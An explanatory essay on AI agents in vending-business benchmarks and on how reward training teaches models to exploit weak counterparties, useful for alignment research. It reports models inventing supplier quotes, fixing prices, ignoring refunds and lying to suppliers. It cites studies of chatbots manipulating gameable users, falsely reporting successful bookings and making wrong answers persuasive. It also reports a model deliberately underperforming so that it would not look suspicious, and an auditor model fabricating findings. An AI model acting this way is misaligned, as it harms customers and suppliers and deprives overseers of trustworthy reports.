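| Conduct | Case from the tests | A way to gain $35 |
|---|---|---|
| Better operations | Opus 4.7 kept its machine stocked, while Opus 4.8 often left it mostly empty | Sell 50 more sodas at a profit of 70 cents each |
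| Hard bargaining | Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for sodas at $1.00 | Persuade the supplier to sell 100 sodas at $1.00 |
| Profiting from distress | Opus 4.6 sold to a rival that was short of stock | Sell the rival 100 sodas at 35 cents above cost |
| Collusion | Opus 4.8 agreed with rivals to raise drink prices | Charge 35 cents more on 100 sodas |
| Deceit | Opus 5.5 claimed that it already paid $1.00 | Get 100 sodas at $1.00 by inventing the quote |
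| Keeping what it owes | Opus 5 ignored refund requests | Ignore $35 of valid requests |

Each of these raises the final balance by $35, so nobody could tell them apart by looking only at the balance, but their effects on other people are very different. Keeping the machine stocked creates value because more customers get a drink they want. Hard bargaining and the lie both move money from the supplier to the agent, but the lie also leaves the supplier with a false idea of the market. Collusion takes money from customers and prevents some sales that would have benefited both sides.

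More detailed accounts would help only a little. They would separate refunds from purchases, but an entry for 100 sodas at $1.00 would look the same whether the agent bargained hard or used deceit. To tell which it did, someone has to compare the agent's emails with the prices it actually saw, as Andon Labs does.

The balance also depends on how well the agent avoids being cheated, so an agent that never exploits anyone can still raise its score a lot by spotting scams. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership".

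### Does misconduct pay?

Some individual lies seem to have saved money. Opus 4.6 got a 40 percent discount after claiming to be a loyal customer, and Opus 5.5 saved 35 cents per soda after inventing a quote. But the second supplier might have agreed to $1.00 without the lie, so even in these cases we can't tell exactly how much the lies saved.

The gain from withholding refunds was small. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across its six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 per game, or 1.5 percent of its final balance, and it still finished about $400 ahead of Opus 5. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that there was no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails. In a real business, unhappy customers might complain publicly or ask their bank to reverse the payment, so the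 simulation probably makes withholding refunds look more profitable than it would be.

Comparing whole models is less informative. These are each model's average balance in solo runs and the conduct Andon Labs reported in either solo or Arena runs.

| Model | Solo balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
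| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, fixed prices, ignored refund requests |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Invented quotes, fixed prices, withheld refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds |

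The two models that dealt honestly with suppliers came first and last. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena but made about $3,400 less when each played alone. Its Arena win shows that a model can beat a dishonest rival without lying, but Opus 4.7 may still have gained from lying.

Opus 4.8, the best apparent evidence that good conduct lowers earnings, behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, but it also made many mistakes unrelated to ethics. It fell for scams, left its machine empty, and kept the price of Coke well above its rivals' even after sales stopped. It also reasoned for too long. On its highest reasoning setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens (units of text) as Opus 4.7. Because models can only keep a limited amount of text in view, Opus 4.8 condensed its records more than twice as often and probably lost useful details. On a lower setting it did much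 better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. According to a post listed on Backlist, Anthropic's own report on the model also identified weakness against adversarial agents as a cause.

Honesty may still explain part of the gap. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and one of its methods was to invent quotes. Andon Labs has not published an estimate of how much of the discount came from the lies.

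Opus 5.5, unlike Opus 5, refused to collude, but that can't explain why it earned 17 percent less than Opus 5 in the solo test, where there are no rivals to collude with.

A fairer test would keep the model the same. Andon Labs could save a run just before the agent writes to a supplier, then continue it many times with the false quote and many times with an honest request for the same price. The difference in the average price offered would show how much the lie affected the price. The supplier in this test is simulated, though, and a real one might be harder to fool or might stop dealing with a customer it caught lying.

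Even if lying does make money, models could gain far more by running the business better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. By comparison, Opus 4.6 saved only hundreds of dollars on refunds.

### What critics say about the tests

The most basic limitation of these tests is that they ranked the models by final balance but did not train them on it. The results therefore show how existing models pursue a profit goal. Andon Labs suggests that models misbehave when their training rewards it, but these tests can't establish what caused the behaviour.

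Critics also argue that the instructions invite ruthlessness. People discussing the Opus 4.7 results cited a line telling the model to "do whatever it takes" to maximize its balance. Albert Carr compared business to poker, and on that view a model could reasonably treat invented price quotes as part of the game, especially when some suppliers are trying to cheat it. Others reply that players in such games have all agreed to the deception, and that nothing in the instructions suggests such an agreement here. The behaviour of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra supports this reply, because both pursued the same goal without lying to suppliers. Still, adding one sentence to the instructions might change models' behaviour a lot. TechRepublic describes another benchmark in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

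A harder problem is that the models often know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". If a model lies only because it believes nobody can be hurt, it might be honest with real suppliers. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, replies that people can tell a video game from reality, but nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. Fable 5 also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later did it anyway. But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect, rather than conduct that does the most harm.

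Awareness of a test can also make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57 versus 53 percent). Good behaviour in a recognisable test is therefore weak evidence about how the newest models would run a real business.

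Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, was more reassuring in Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), saying that the models people use have had extra training to reinforce good behaviour, but Opus 4.6 was itself a finished product. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models in its standard audits, but those audits don't combine a profit goal with competitors and weak oversight as the Arena does. The Arena's management answered complaints only with an automatic reply and never stepped in. Anthropic, which sells the model, and Andon Labs, which sells evaluations, both have a commercial interest in the outcome.

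Most results come from five or six runs per model, and the balances vary widely. Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,181 for Opus 4.7, so the $245 difference between their balances means little. It also cautions against reading too much into the five Arena runs in which Fable 5 started every cartel. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

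Andon Labs has since run a test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which avoids the problem of simulated customers. Models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, under rules that banned cold outreach and required easy refunds. All 15 lost money. A business selling funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, while one called Exhibit Volume sold nothing and lost $18. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten it.

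## What does training on such rewards reinforce?

Training on profit teaches an agent to charge hurried buyers more if such buyers are common or if the agent can recognise them. Deducting an allowance for easy buyers from the reward usually doesn't change what the agent learns. Models trained on approval have learned to single out people who are easily pleased and to make wrong answers more convincing. Researchers disagree about how much these habits carry over to other tasks.

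### One update on the 40/100 bargain

Suppose the seller from the earlier bargain, whose item cost 40, can ask either 95 or 70. It can't tell buyers apart, and it asks 95 with probability *p*. A policy gradient method adjusts this probability after each deal. It does so through an internal number θ, where

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ)

so *p* rises with θ but always stays between 0 and 1. After each deal, θ changes by

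learning rate × (reward − baseline) × slope

The learning rate is a small constant that sets the step size. The baseline is a reference level for the reward, set to 0 for now. The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen price's probability rises with θ, which is 1 − *p* for an ask of 95 and −*p* for an ask of 70. A positive reward therefore makes the chosen price more likely, and a larger reward raises its probability more.

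Suppose 80 percent of buyers are hurried and the seller at first asks each of the two prices half the time. The table leaves out the learning rate.

| Buyer | Ask | Share of deals | Reward | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 95 | 40% | 55 | +27.5 |
| Hurried | 70 | 40% | 30 | −15 |
| Competent | 95 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Competent | 70 | 10% | 30 | −15 |

Weighted by how often each deal occurs, the changes average +3.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one average step raises the probability of asking 95 from 50 to about 59 percent. If a share *h* of buyers is hurried, then

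average change in θ = learning rate × *p*(1 − *p*) × (55*h* − 30)

The last bracket is the average reward from asking 95 minus the reward from asking 70. It is positive when more than about 55 percent of buyers are hurried, the threshold found earlier, and training then turns the agent into the stubborn seller. If only half the buyers are hurried, the same calculation gives −0.625, and the agent drifts towards asking 70.

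The updates would be identical if the 80 percent who accept 95 were competent buyers with no cheaper way to get the item.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also makes a settled habit slow to change. It is 0.25 when the seller asks each price equally often, but only about 0.01 when the seller asks 95 in 99 percent of deals. If every buyer then became competent, the seller would earn nothing from almost every deal, yet its average update would be about 25 times smaller than that of a seller still trying both prices. It would rarely ask 70, so it would rarely receive the reward for selling at that price.

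### What changes when the agent can recognise hurry

An agent that can tell the two kinds of buyer apart can learn a separate probability for each. Asking 95 instead of 70 earns 25 more from hurried buyers and 30 less from competent ones, so the agent learns to ask hurried buyers for 95 and competent buyers for 70. It learns this whatever the mix, because *h* affects only how often it trains on each kind. It then earns 30 + 25*h* per deal. If 2 percent of buyers are hurried, that is 30.50, and a developer watching average profit would probably miss the gain of 0.50.

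Real signs of hurry are less reliable. Suppose that 20 buyers in 100 are hurried and that 12 of them mention needing the item today, as do eight of the 80 competent buyers. Of the 20 people who mention it, 60 percent are hurried, which is above the 55 percent threshold, so the agent learns to ask all of them for 95. It earns 660 from the 12 who accept, 60 more than the 600 it would have earned by asking all 20 for 70. The eight competent buyers leave, and each departure destroys a surplus of 60, for a total loss of 480.

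The flexible seller described earlier can profit from hurried buyers without recognising them. If it loses nothing by coming down from 95 to 70, opening at 95 earns more on average as long as some buyers are hurried, so training will reinforce opening at 95 with every buyer.

### Why a baseline leaves the incentive in place

Developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward because it makes learning steadier. One natural choice is the agent's average reward from that kind of buyer. For a seller that asks each price half the time, this average is 42.5 with hurried buyers and 15 with competent ones.

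| Buyer | Ask | Share of deals | Reward minus baseline | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 95 | 40% | +12.5 | +6.25 |
| Hurried | 70 | 40% | −12.5 | +6.25 |
| Competent | 95 | 10% | −15 | −7.5 |
| Competent | 70 | 10% | +15 | −7.5 |

The average change is still +3.5, but the standard deviation has fallen from about 20 to 5.5, so the agent learns the same thing from fewer deals.

This happens with any baseline that depends only on the buyer. Subtracting an amount *b* changes the average update by

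−*b* × [*p* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) × (−*p*)] = 0

The same holds for any number of possible actions. Their probabilities add up to 1, so if every action gets the same reward, the equal upward pushes on those probabilities cancel out.

A developer might try to stop rewarding exploitation by deducting 25 from every deal with a hurried buyer, since such buyers are easy to exploit, but the agent would still learn to ask them for the higher price. Asking 95 would then earn 30, the same as a fair deal with a competent buyer, while asking 70 would earn only 5. The agent learns from the difference between these rewards, which is still 25. To change what it learns, a deduction has to depend on the price asked as well as on the buyer.

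The proof has one exception, because it assumes that the agent meets a buyer before it acts. If the agent also chooses whom to approach, and the developer applies the deduction to that choice too, a hurried buyer is worth no more to the agent than a competent one. The agent then has no reason to seek out hurried buyers, although it will still overcharge any it meets. A deduction could have had this partial effect in Project Deal, where agents picked their own trading partners.

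### What dividing by the spread changes

Standard GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. If each group contains attempts to sell to the same buyer, the rewards are 55 and 30 for a hurried buyer and 0 and 30 for a competent one. Dividing by the spread makes the gap of 25 for the hurried buyer count as much as the gap of 30 for the competent one.

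If a seller can't tell buyers apart, this means it learns to ask 95 once the share of hurried buyers passes 50 percent, rather than 55. When 52 percent of buyers are hurried, the agent learns to ask 95 even though that earns an average of 28.60 and asking 70 earns 30.

The division makes small errors matter more. A buyer who could be talked into paying 71 instead of 70 would normally teach the agent little, because the gain is only 1. After the division, the lesson is as strong as if the buyer could be talked into paying 95, provided nothing else makes the rewards vary. In a realistic negotiation, other differences between attempts would add to the spread and weaken the effect. Some methods of this type leave the division out, as *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) notes. That restores the original threshold, but it doesn't stop the agent from learning to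 charge hurried buyers more.

### Finding the few people who are easy to please

The arithmetic implies that an agent able to recognise weak counterparties will learn to exploit them even when they are rare. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this in a chatbot. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They did not use a policy gradient, but preliminary tests with another method gave similar results, and they attribute the behaviour to the flawed ratings.

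In one setting, simulated users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use or theft. Some were "gameable", meaning they gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The others rewarded sensible advice. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged those users and still gave the rest appropriate advice. Background information in the conversation hinted at which users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot also targeted gameable users when Williams and colleagues left out any statement that those users were gullible.

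A gameable user's thumbs-up, like the hurried buyer's acceptance of 95, earns the model full reward but leaves the person worse off by their own goals. A model that treated all users alike would have had little incentive to encourage drug use for the sake of 2 percent of ratings, but the ability to personalise answers removed that restraint.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool's output, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. These users were more like the buyer who had to take the seller's word about its cost than the hurried buyer, because they hadn't overlooked anything they could have checked.

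The users were language models, and Williams and colleagues describe some of the feedback as unrealistic. In one setting, for example, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and those who did it always had a good experience. The targeting result requires only that a few people behave like this and that the model can find them.

### Making wrong answers more convincing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that imitates people's judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied it to one small model that answered questions about long passages and another that wrote programs. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the models' answers. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten, and both groups earned more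 for judging correctly.

For programming, the researchers modelled the reward on a hurried reviewer. In a pilot study, reviewers had written only two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. For reading, they tried two rewards, one learned from judgements of similar answers and one from general preferences between chatbots.

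| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were barely more correct than before. Each reading question had two options, so reviewers who were wrong 58.5 percent of the time did worse than chance. The trained model invented more believable evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so reviewers relied on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them.

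Both models had learned to satisfy an automatic stand-in rather than these reviewers, and the habit carried over to people with similar weaknesses. When Wen and colleagues trained on a reward that measured actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This comes close to replacing a weak counterparty with a competent one during training, and it suggests that flaws in the reward caused most of the misleading behaviour.

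In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the counterparty is an audience. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training reinforced the message the majority preferred and, in the version shown here, also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. A separate model then checked the messages for false claims.

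| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The increases were large in relative terms (disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled) but small in absolute terms, and they can't explain most of the models' success. Llama's false sales claims rose by 0.32 percentage points, so even if every additional false pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, that would account for only 0.32 of the 5.93 points gained. The rest may have come from clearer or livelier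 writing. In a test with real people, the trained Llama's product descriptions won 520 of 925 comparisons with the original model's.

El and Zou's figures suggest that a reward based on an audience's choices reinforces both good writing and unverifiable claims, and that training usually produces some of each. This is weaker than their own claim that competitive success makes models less honest, but it fits the figures better. Llama's posts, for example, became both more popular and more accurate.

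### Does the habit spread to other tasks?

An agent that has learned to overcharge hurried buyers may have learned something specific to those buyers or something broader, such as doing whatever increases its reward. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour a model learned on one topic consistently appeared on related topics, and often in quite different settings. Yet standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and when 2 percent of users were gameable, the models scored the same as before training.

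The broader possibility is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards and acts on that. A reward-seeking model is hard to identify because it behaves just like an obedient one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training two copies of a model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

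The test used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
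|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from learning that the grader valued honesty. The same pattern appeared with harmless preferences about coding style. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or the law when they conflicted, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

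Højmark and colleagues also tested models trained to cheat on coding tests. Learning about the grader's style preferences shifted the original gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points and the version trained to cheat by 86. Kimi K2.5 shifted by 2 points before this training and by 15 after it. They cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, which found that training on open cheating made models misbehave in unrelated situations too.

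Varied training might favour a general habit over narrow tricks. If training covers 100 equally common tasks, a trick that works on only one of them earns extra reward in 1 percent of attempts, while pleasing the grader can earn it in all of them. *Physics of RL* builds a simple mathematical model on this reasoning and suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough diversity makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts as a very unlikely way of reasoning. In trade, an agent trained in one shop would then learn which customers overpay there, while one trained across many markets might learn to look for whatever the other side can't check. This application is a conjecture, since the model wasn't designed for bargaining.

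Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. It introduces a framework for calculating which pressures make a trait more common during training. A developer could in principle use it to estimate how much of an agent's growing toughness comes from deals with weak counterparties.

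### Reasons to expect narrower learning

The evidence for reward-seeking is uneven. Højmark and colleagues found a clear increase on short programming problems and the promise-breaking task, but weaker and mixed results on two other sets of tasks. They treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some situations but not others. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The study was a small course project, and Olmo may differ from o3 in many ways, but it shows that this sort of training doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

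Exploitation can also be very specific. The program that beat KataGo couldn't beat human amateurs, so what it had learned about KataGo's weakness was useless against most other opponents. What an agent carries over to new situations may depend on what stands out during training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments and found that prominent features drove how agents generalised. If the hurried buyers in training all wrote short messages, an agent might go on to charge 95 to anyone who writes briefly, hurried or not.

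People who bluff at poker don't generally lie to their families, and a model may also be able to keep a game separate from everything else. Carr's defence of business bluffing depends on such a boundary. Developers can set one in a model's instructions through inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a normally unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this case, so that it can earn the reward without learning to defy its instructions. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly limits the spread of bad behaviour, though models trained this way can still generalise in undesirable ways.

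How far the cheating studies apply to trade depends partly on whether cheating spreads to other behaviour because it conflicts with instructions. A model that cheats on a coding test gets its reward against its developer's wishes, whereas a seller told to maximise profit is doing what its developer asked when it charges a hurried buyer 95. If the conflict is what makes cheating spread, open hard bargaining should spread less. The risk would be greater where a model is told to be honest but gets a higher reward for lying, as in El and Zou's experiment.

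None of these studies settles the question, because none trains identical agents on identical tasks and varies only how competent their counterparties are. Williams and colleagues come closest where the counterparties are people. They varied the share of gameable users, but that also changed how often harmful answers earned reward. Wen and colleagues compared a flawed reward with a correct one, but they tested the models on the same kind of task they had trained on. A direct test would train one copy of a selling agent on hurried buyers and another on competent ones, then give both an unrelated job, such as advising a rushed customer.

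### When the weak counterparty is the user or the overseer

The people an agent works for can also be hurried or mistaken. A user who asks for a quick summary before a meeting has little time to check it, and a reviewer with three minutes to assess an answer is under similar pressure to the buyer who needs the item today. If an agent has learned the general lesson that people under pressure accept worse terms, it can take advantage of its own user without learning anything new, and the user may not notice. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent were about as satisfied as everyone else.

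Users are in some ways more vulnerable to exploitation than professional reviewers. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the particular reviewer who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on reviewers on average. A user reveals much more through the conversation and any stored history.

Reviewers also make errors, and those errors determine what the model learns next. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. With their first two scoring methods, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions that it hadn't established. The scores were meant to reward good investigation, but convincing reports scored just as well.

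Testing may not reveal the problem either. If a chatbot misbehaves with only 2 percent of users, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36 percent chance of missing them all. A model can also adjust to the possibility of being checked. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted worse work, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

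Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning is candid. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained chatbot a private space to think before answering, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading programs from their models' internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing, although a similar one had detected deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly.

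Greater effort by reviewers may not be enough to catch faulty programs. The programmers in that study spent slightly longer on the trained model's work than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they still accepted many more faulty programs from the trained model.

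## How could a training environment reward competence rather than others' errors?

A developer could reward an agent for what it would have earned from a competent counterparty, for the value it creates, or for its profit minus whatever came from the other side's mistakes. Real markets rarely provide the information needed to calculate these rewards, but a simulator can, because the developer sets each side's true values and can replay the same deal with a different counterparty. Each reward has side effects, such as teaching the agent to give too much away.

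### Replaying a deal with a different counterparty

To measure where an agent's profit comes from, a developer could write a fixed set of deals and run each one with several counterparties. A competent counterparty could be a very strong model or a program that calculates equilibrium offers, and a weak one could be a small model. A hurried counterparty should come in two versions, one that only acts as if it loses money by waiting and one that really does, and so may be right to pay more.

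The developer would then report three figures:

- Value created is the surplus from the deal as a share of the largest surplus possible.
- Share captured is the agent's profit divided by the surplus from the deal.
- Gain from counterparty error is the agent's profit minus what it earns in the same deal from a competent counterparty with the same needs.

Other agents should also take the tested agent's place, to show whether a weak buyer overpays every seller or only this one.

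Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Five models each traded the same 600 items with every model, including a copy of themselves, as both buyer and seller. OpenAI's o3 took 67.7 percent of the surplus in completed deals when it sold to a copy of itself and 88.4 percent when it sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash. If o3 counts as a competent buyer, about 21 percentage points of its share against Flash came from Flash's weakness as a buyer.

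For 200 of the items, the seller's cost was above the buyer's value, so no price could benefit both. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 percent of these cases when o3 was the buyer. Its average across all five buyers was 2.3 percent, so it never did this with the other four. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the same pattern, at 9.5 and 1.9 percent. So o3 induced errors that these sellers did not make with other buyers, and Bergemann and colleagues suggest that its aggressive bargaining pressured them. Training a buyer on its own profit would reinforce this conduct even though such deals destroy value. If an item cost the seller 60 and is worth 50 to the buyer, a sale at 45 earns the buyer 5 and costs the seller 15.

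Reporting separate figures for deals reached and value claimed per deal can also change which agents look good. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between agents that followed instructions written by competition entrants. Agents with friendlier instructions reached more deals but claimed less value in each deal on average. In negotiations over several issues, the extra deals more than made up for the lower value per deal.

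Finding the right customer creates value too. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a selling agent had a limited number of messages to divide among buyers with hidden budgets. Training on profit taught it to look for buyers with high budgets and to bargain harder with them. If an item costs 40, selling it to someone who values it at 100 instead of 70 raises the surplus from 30 to 60, while a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Profit combines these two effects, but a simulator with access to every budget can report them separately.

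The developer should keep some counterparties out of training and use them only for testing. Otherwise, an agent could score well by learning the habits of particular opponents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of multi-agent tests, places trained agents among others they have never encountered.

### A better product or a higher price?

Suppose half of all buyers are hurried. Seller A sells the item from the earlier bargain, which costs 40 and is worth 100, and charges competent buyers 70 and hurried buyers 95. Seller B has raised the item's worth to 120 at no extra cost and charges everyone 80.

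| Measure | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 42.5 | 40 |
| Average share of the surplus | 71% | 50% |
| Profit from competent buyers | 30 | 40 |
| Total surplus per deal | 60 | 80 |
| Average gain from counterparty error | 12.5 | 0 |

A developer who trained on profit would favour A, although B is better for buyers and earns more from competent buyers. Training on the share of the surplus favours A even more strongly, because dividing by the surplus removes the reward for increasing it. Some current training environments use this kind of reward. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a buying agent scores 1 if it pays the seller's minimum price and 0 if it pays its own maximum.

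Suppose the developer deducts *w* times the amount a seller charges above the competent price, taken here as the price that splits the surplus equally. Seller A overcharges by 25 in half its deals, so its score is 42.5 − 12.5*w*. Seller B's score stays at 40, which is higher than A's when *w* exceeds 0.2.

This threshold is too low for an agent that can both improve the item and overcharge hurried buyers. Seller C improves the item as B does, but charges competent buyers 80 and hurried ones 115. Its reward averages 57.5 before the penalty and it overcharges by an average of 17.5, so B beats it only if *w* exceeds 1. With a smaller weight, every extra unit of price adds more to the reward than the penalty takes away. Sellers B and C also tie on total surplus and on profit from competent buyers, because those two measures reward a better product but don't discourage charging hurried people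 more.

### Stronger and more varied counterparties

The simplest remedy is to give the agent fewer errors to exploit. Liu, Chen and colleagues partly did this in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), where they trained Qwen3-30B to buy products from another copy of the same model. They rewarded the buyer for its share of the surplus, but their software blocked any sale below the seller's cost. They then replaced the seller with GPT-5.4.

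| Buyer | Reward with the training seller | Reward with GPT-5.4 selling |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.766 | 0.408 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 0.182 |

The trained buyer's reward fell 47 percent when GPT-5.4 replaced the training seller. If GPT-5.4 counts as a competent seller, that share of the original reward came from the training seller's weakness. But GPT-5.4 as a buyer lost 55 percent of its reward after the same change, so the trained buyer did not depend unusually heavily on a weak seller. The trained buyer still led GPT-5.4 by 0.226, down from 0.364, which suggests that much of what it had learned was useful elsewhere. It reached agreement less often, in 75 percent of negotiations with GPT-5.4 compared with 92 percent in the original test.

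Liu and colleagues also told sellers to plead desperately for a higher price. The trained buyer still earned 0.695, while GPT-5.4 earned 0.380. They present this as resistance to emotional manipulation, which is useful when the seller is bluffing. But if the seller really is desperate, the buyer earns the same reward for taking most of the surplus.

In self-play, the agent's opponents improve as it does. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that an agent trained this way can cycle, forgetting how to beat its earlier versions. Playing all the earlier versions equally often prevents this but wastes many games on easy opponents. A common compromise is to choose each opponent with probability proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the agent's chance of winning. An evenly matched opponent has a weight of 0.25, while one that the agent beats 90 percent of the time has a weight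 of 0.09. Weak opponents therefore supply less of the reward, though the agent still plays them sometimes.

A league also includes outside opponents. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents on the card game Exploding Kittens using several recipes. Two recipes differed only in that one required at least 40 percent of games to be against fixed opponents rather than earlier versions of the agent. Two language models not used in training won 7.3 percent of their games against agents from this recipe and 14.8 percent against agents from the other. But in a playoff among 20 trained agents, agents from the recipe with more fixed opponents did worse, with an average rank of 17.7 compared with 14.0 for agents from the other recipe. The experiment used one random seed per recipe, so chance may explain some of the difference.

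How the developer combines the results also matters. In an example from Ananda Kumar, one agent wins two matches by 70 games to 30 and loses two by 45 to 55. Another wins three matches by 52 to 48 and loses one by 48 to 52. The first wins more games (57.5 percent against 51), but the second beats more opponents. Average profit is like counting games, because one very weak counterparty can make up for several mediocre results.

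Other studies also found that training against a single opponent can teach an agent tactics that work mainly against that opponent. In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game for language models, a model called Luna lost its first four training games against one program and won the next twenty. The tactics it had learned then won only 23 of 80 games against a panel of eight models. *MAGE* (2026) found that training against varied opponents at noughts and crosses gave slightly worse results against one search program but better results against a stronger version.

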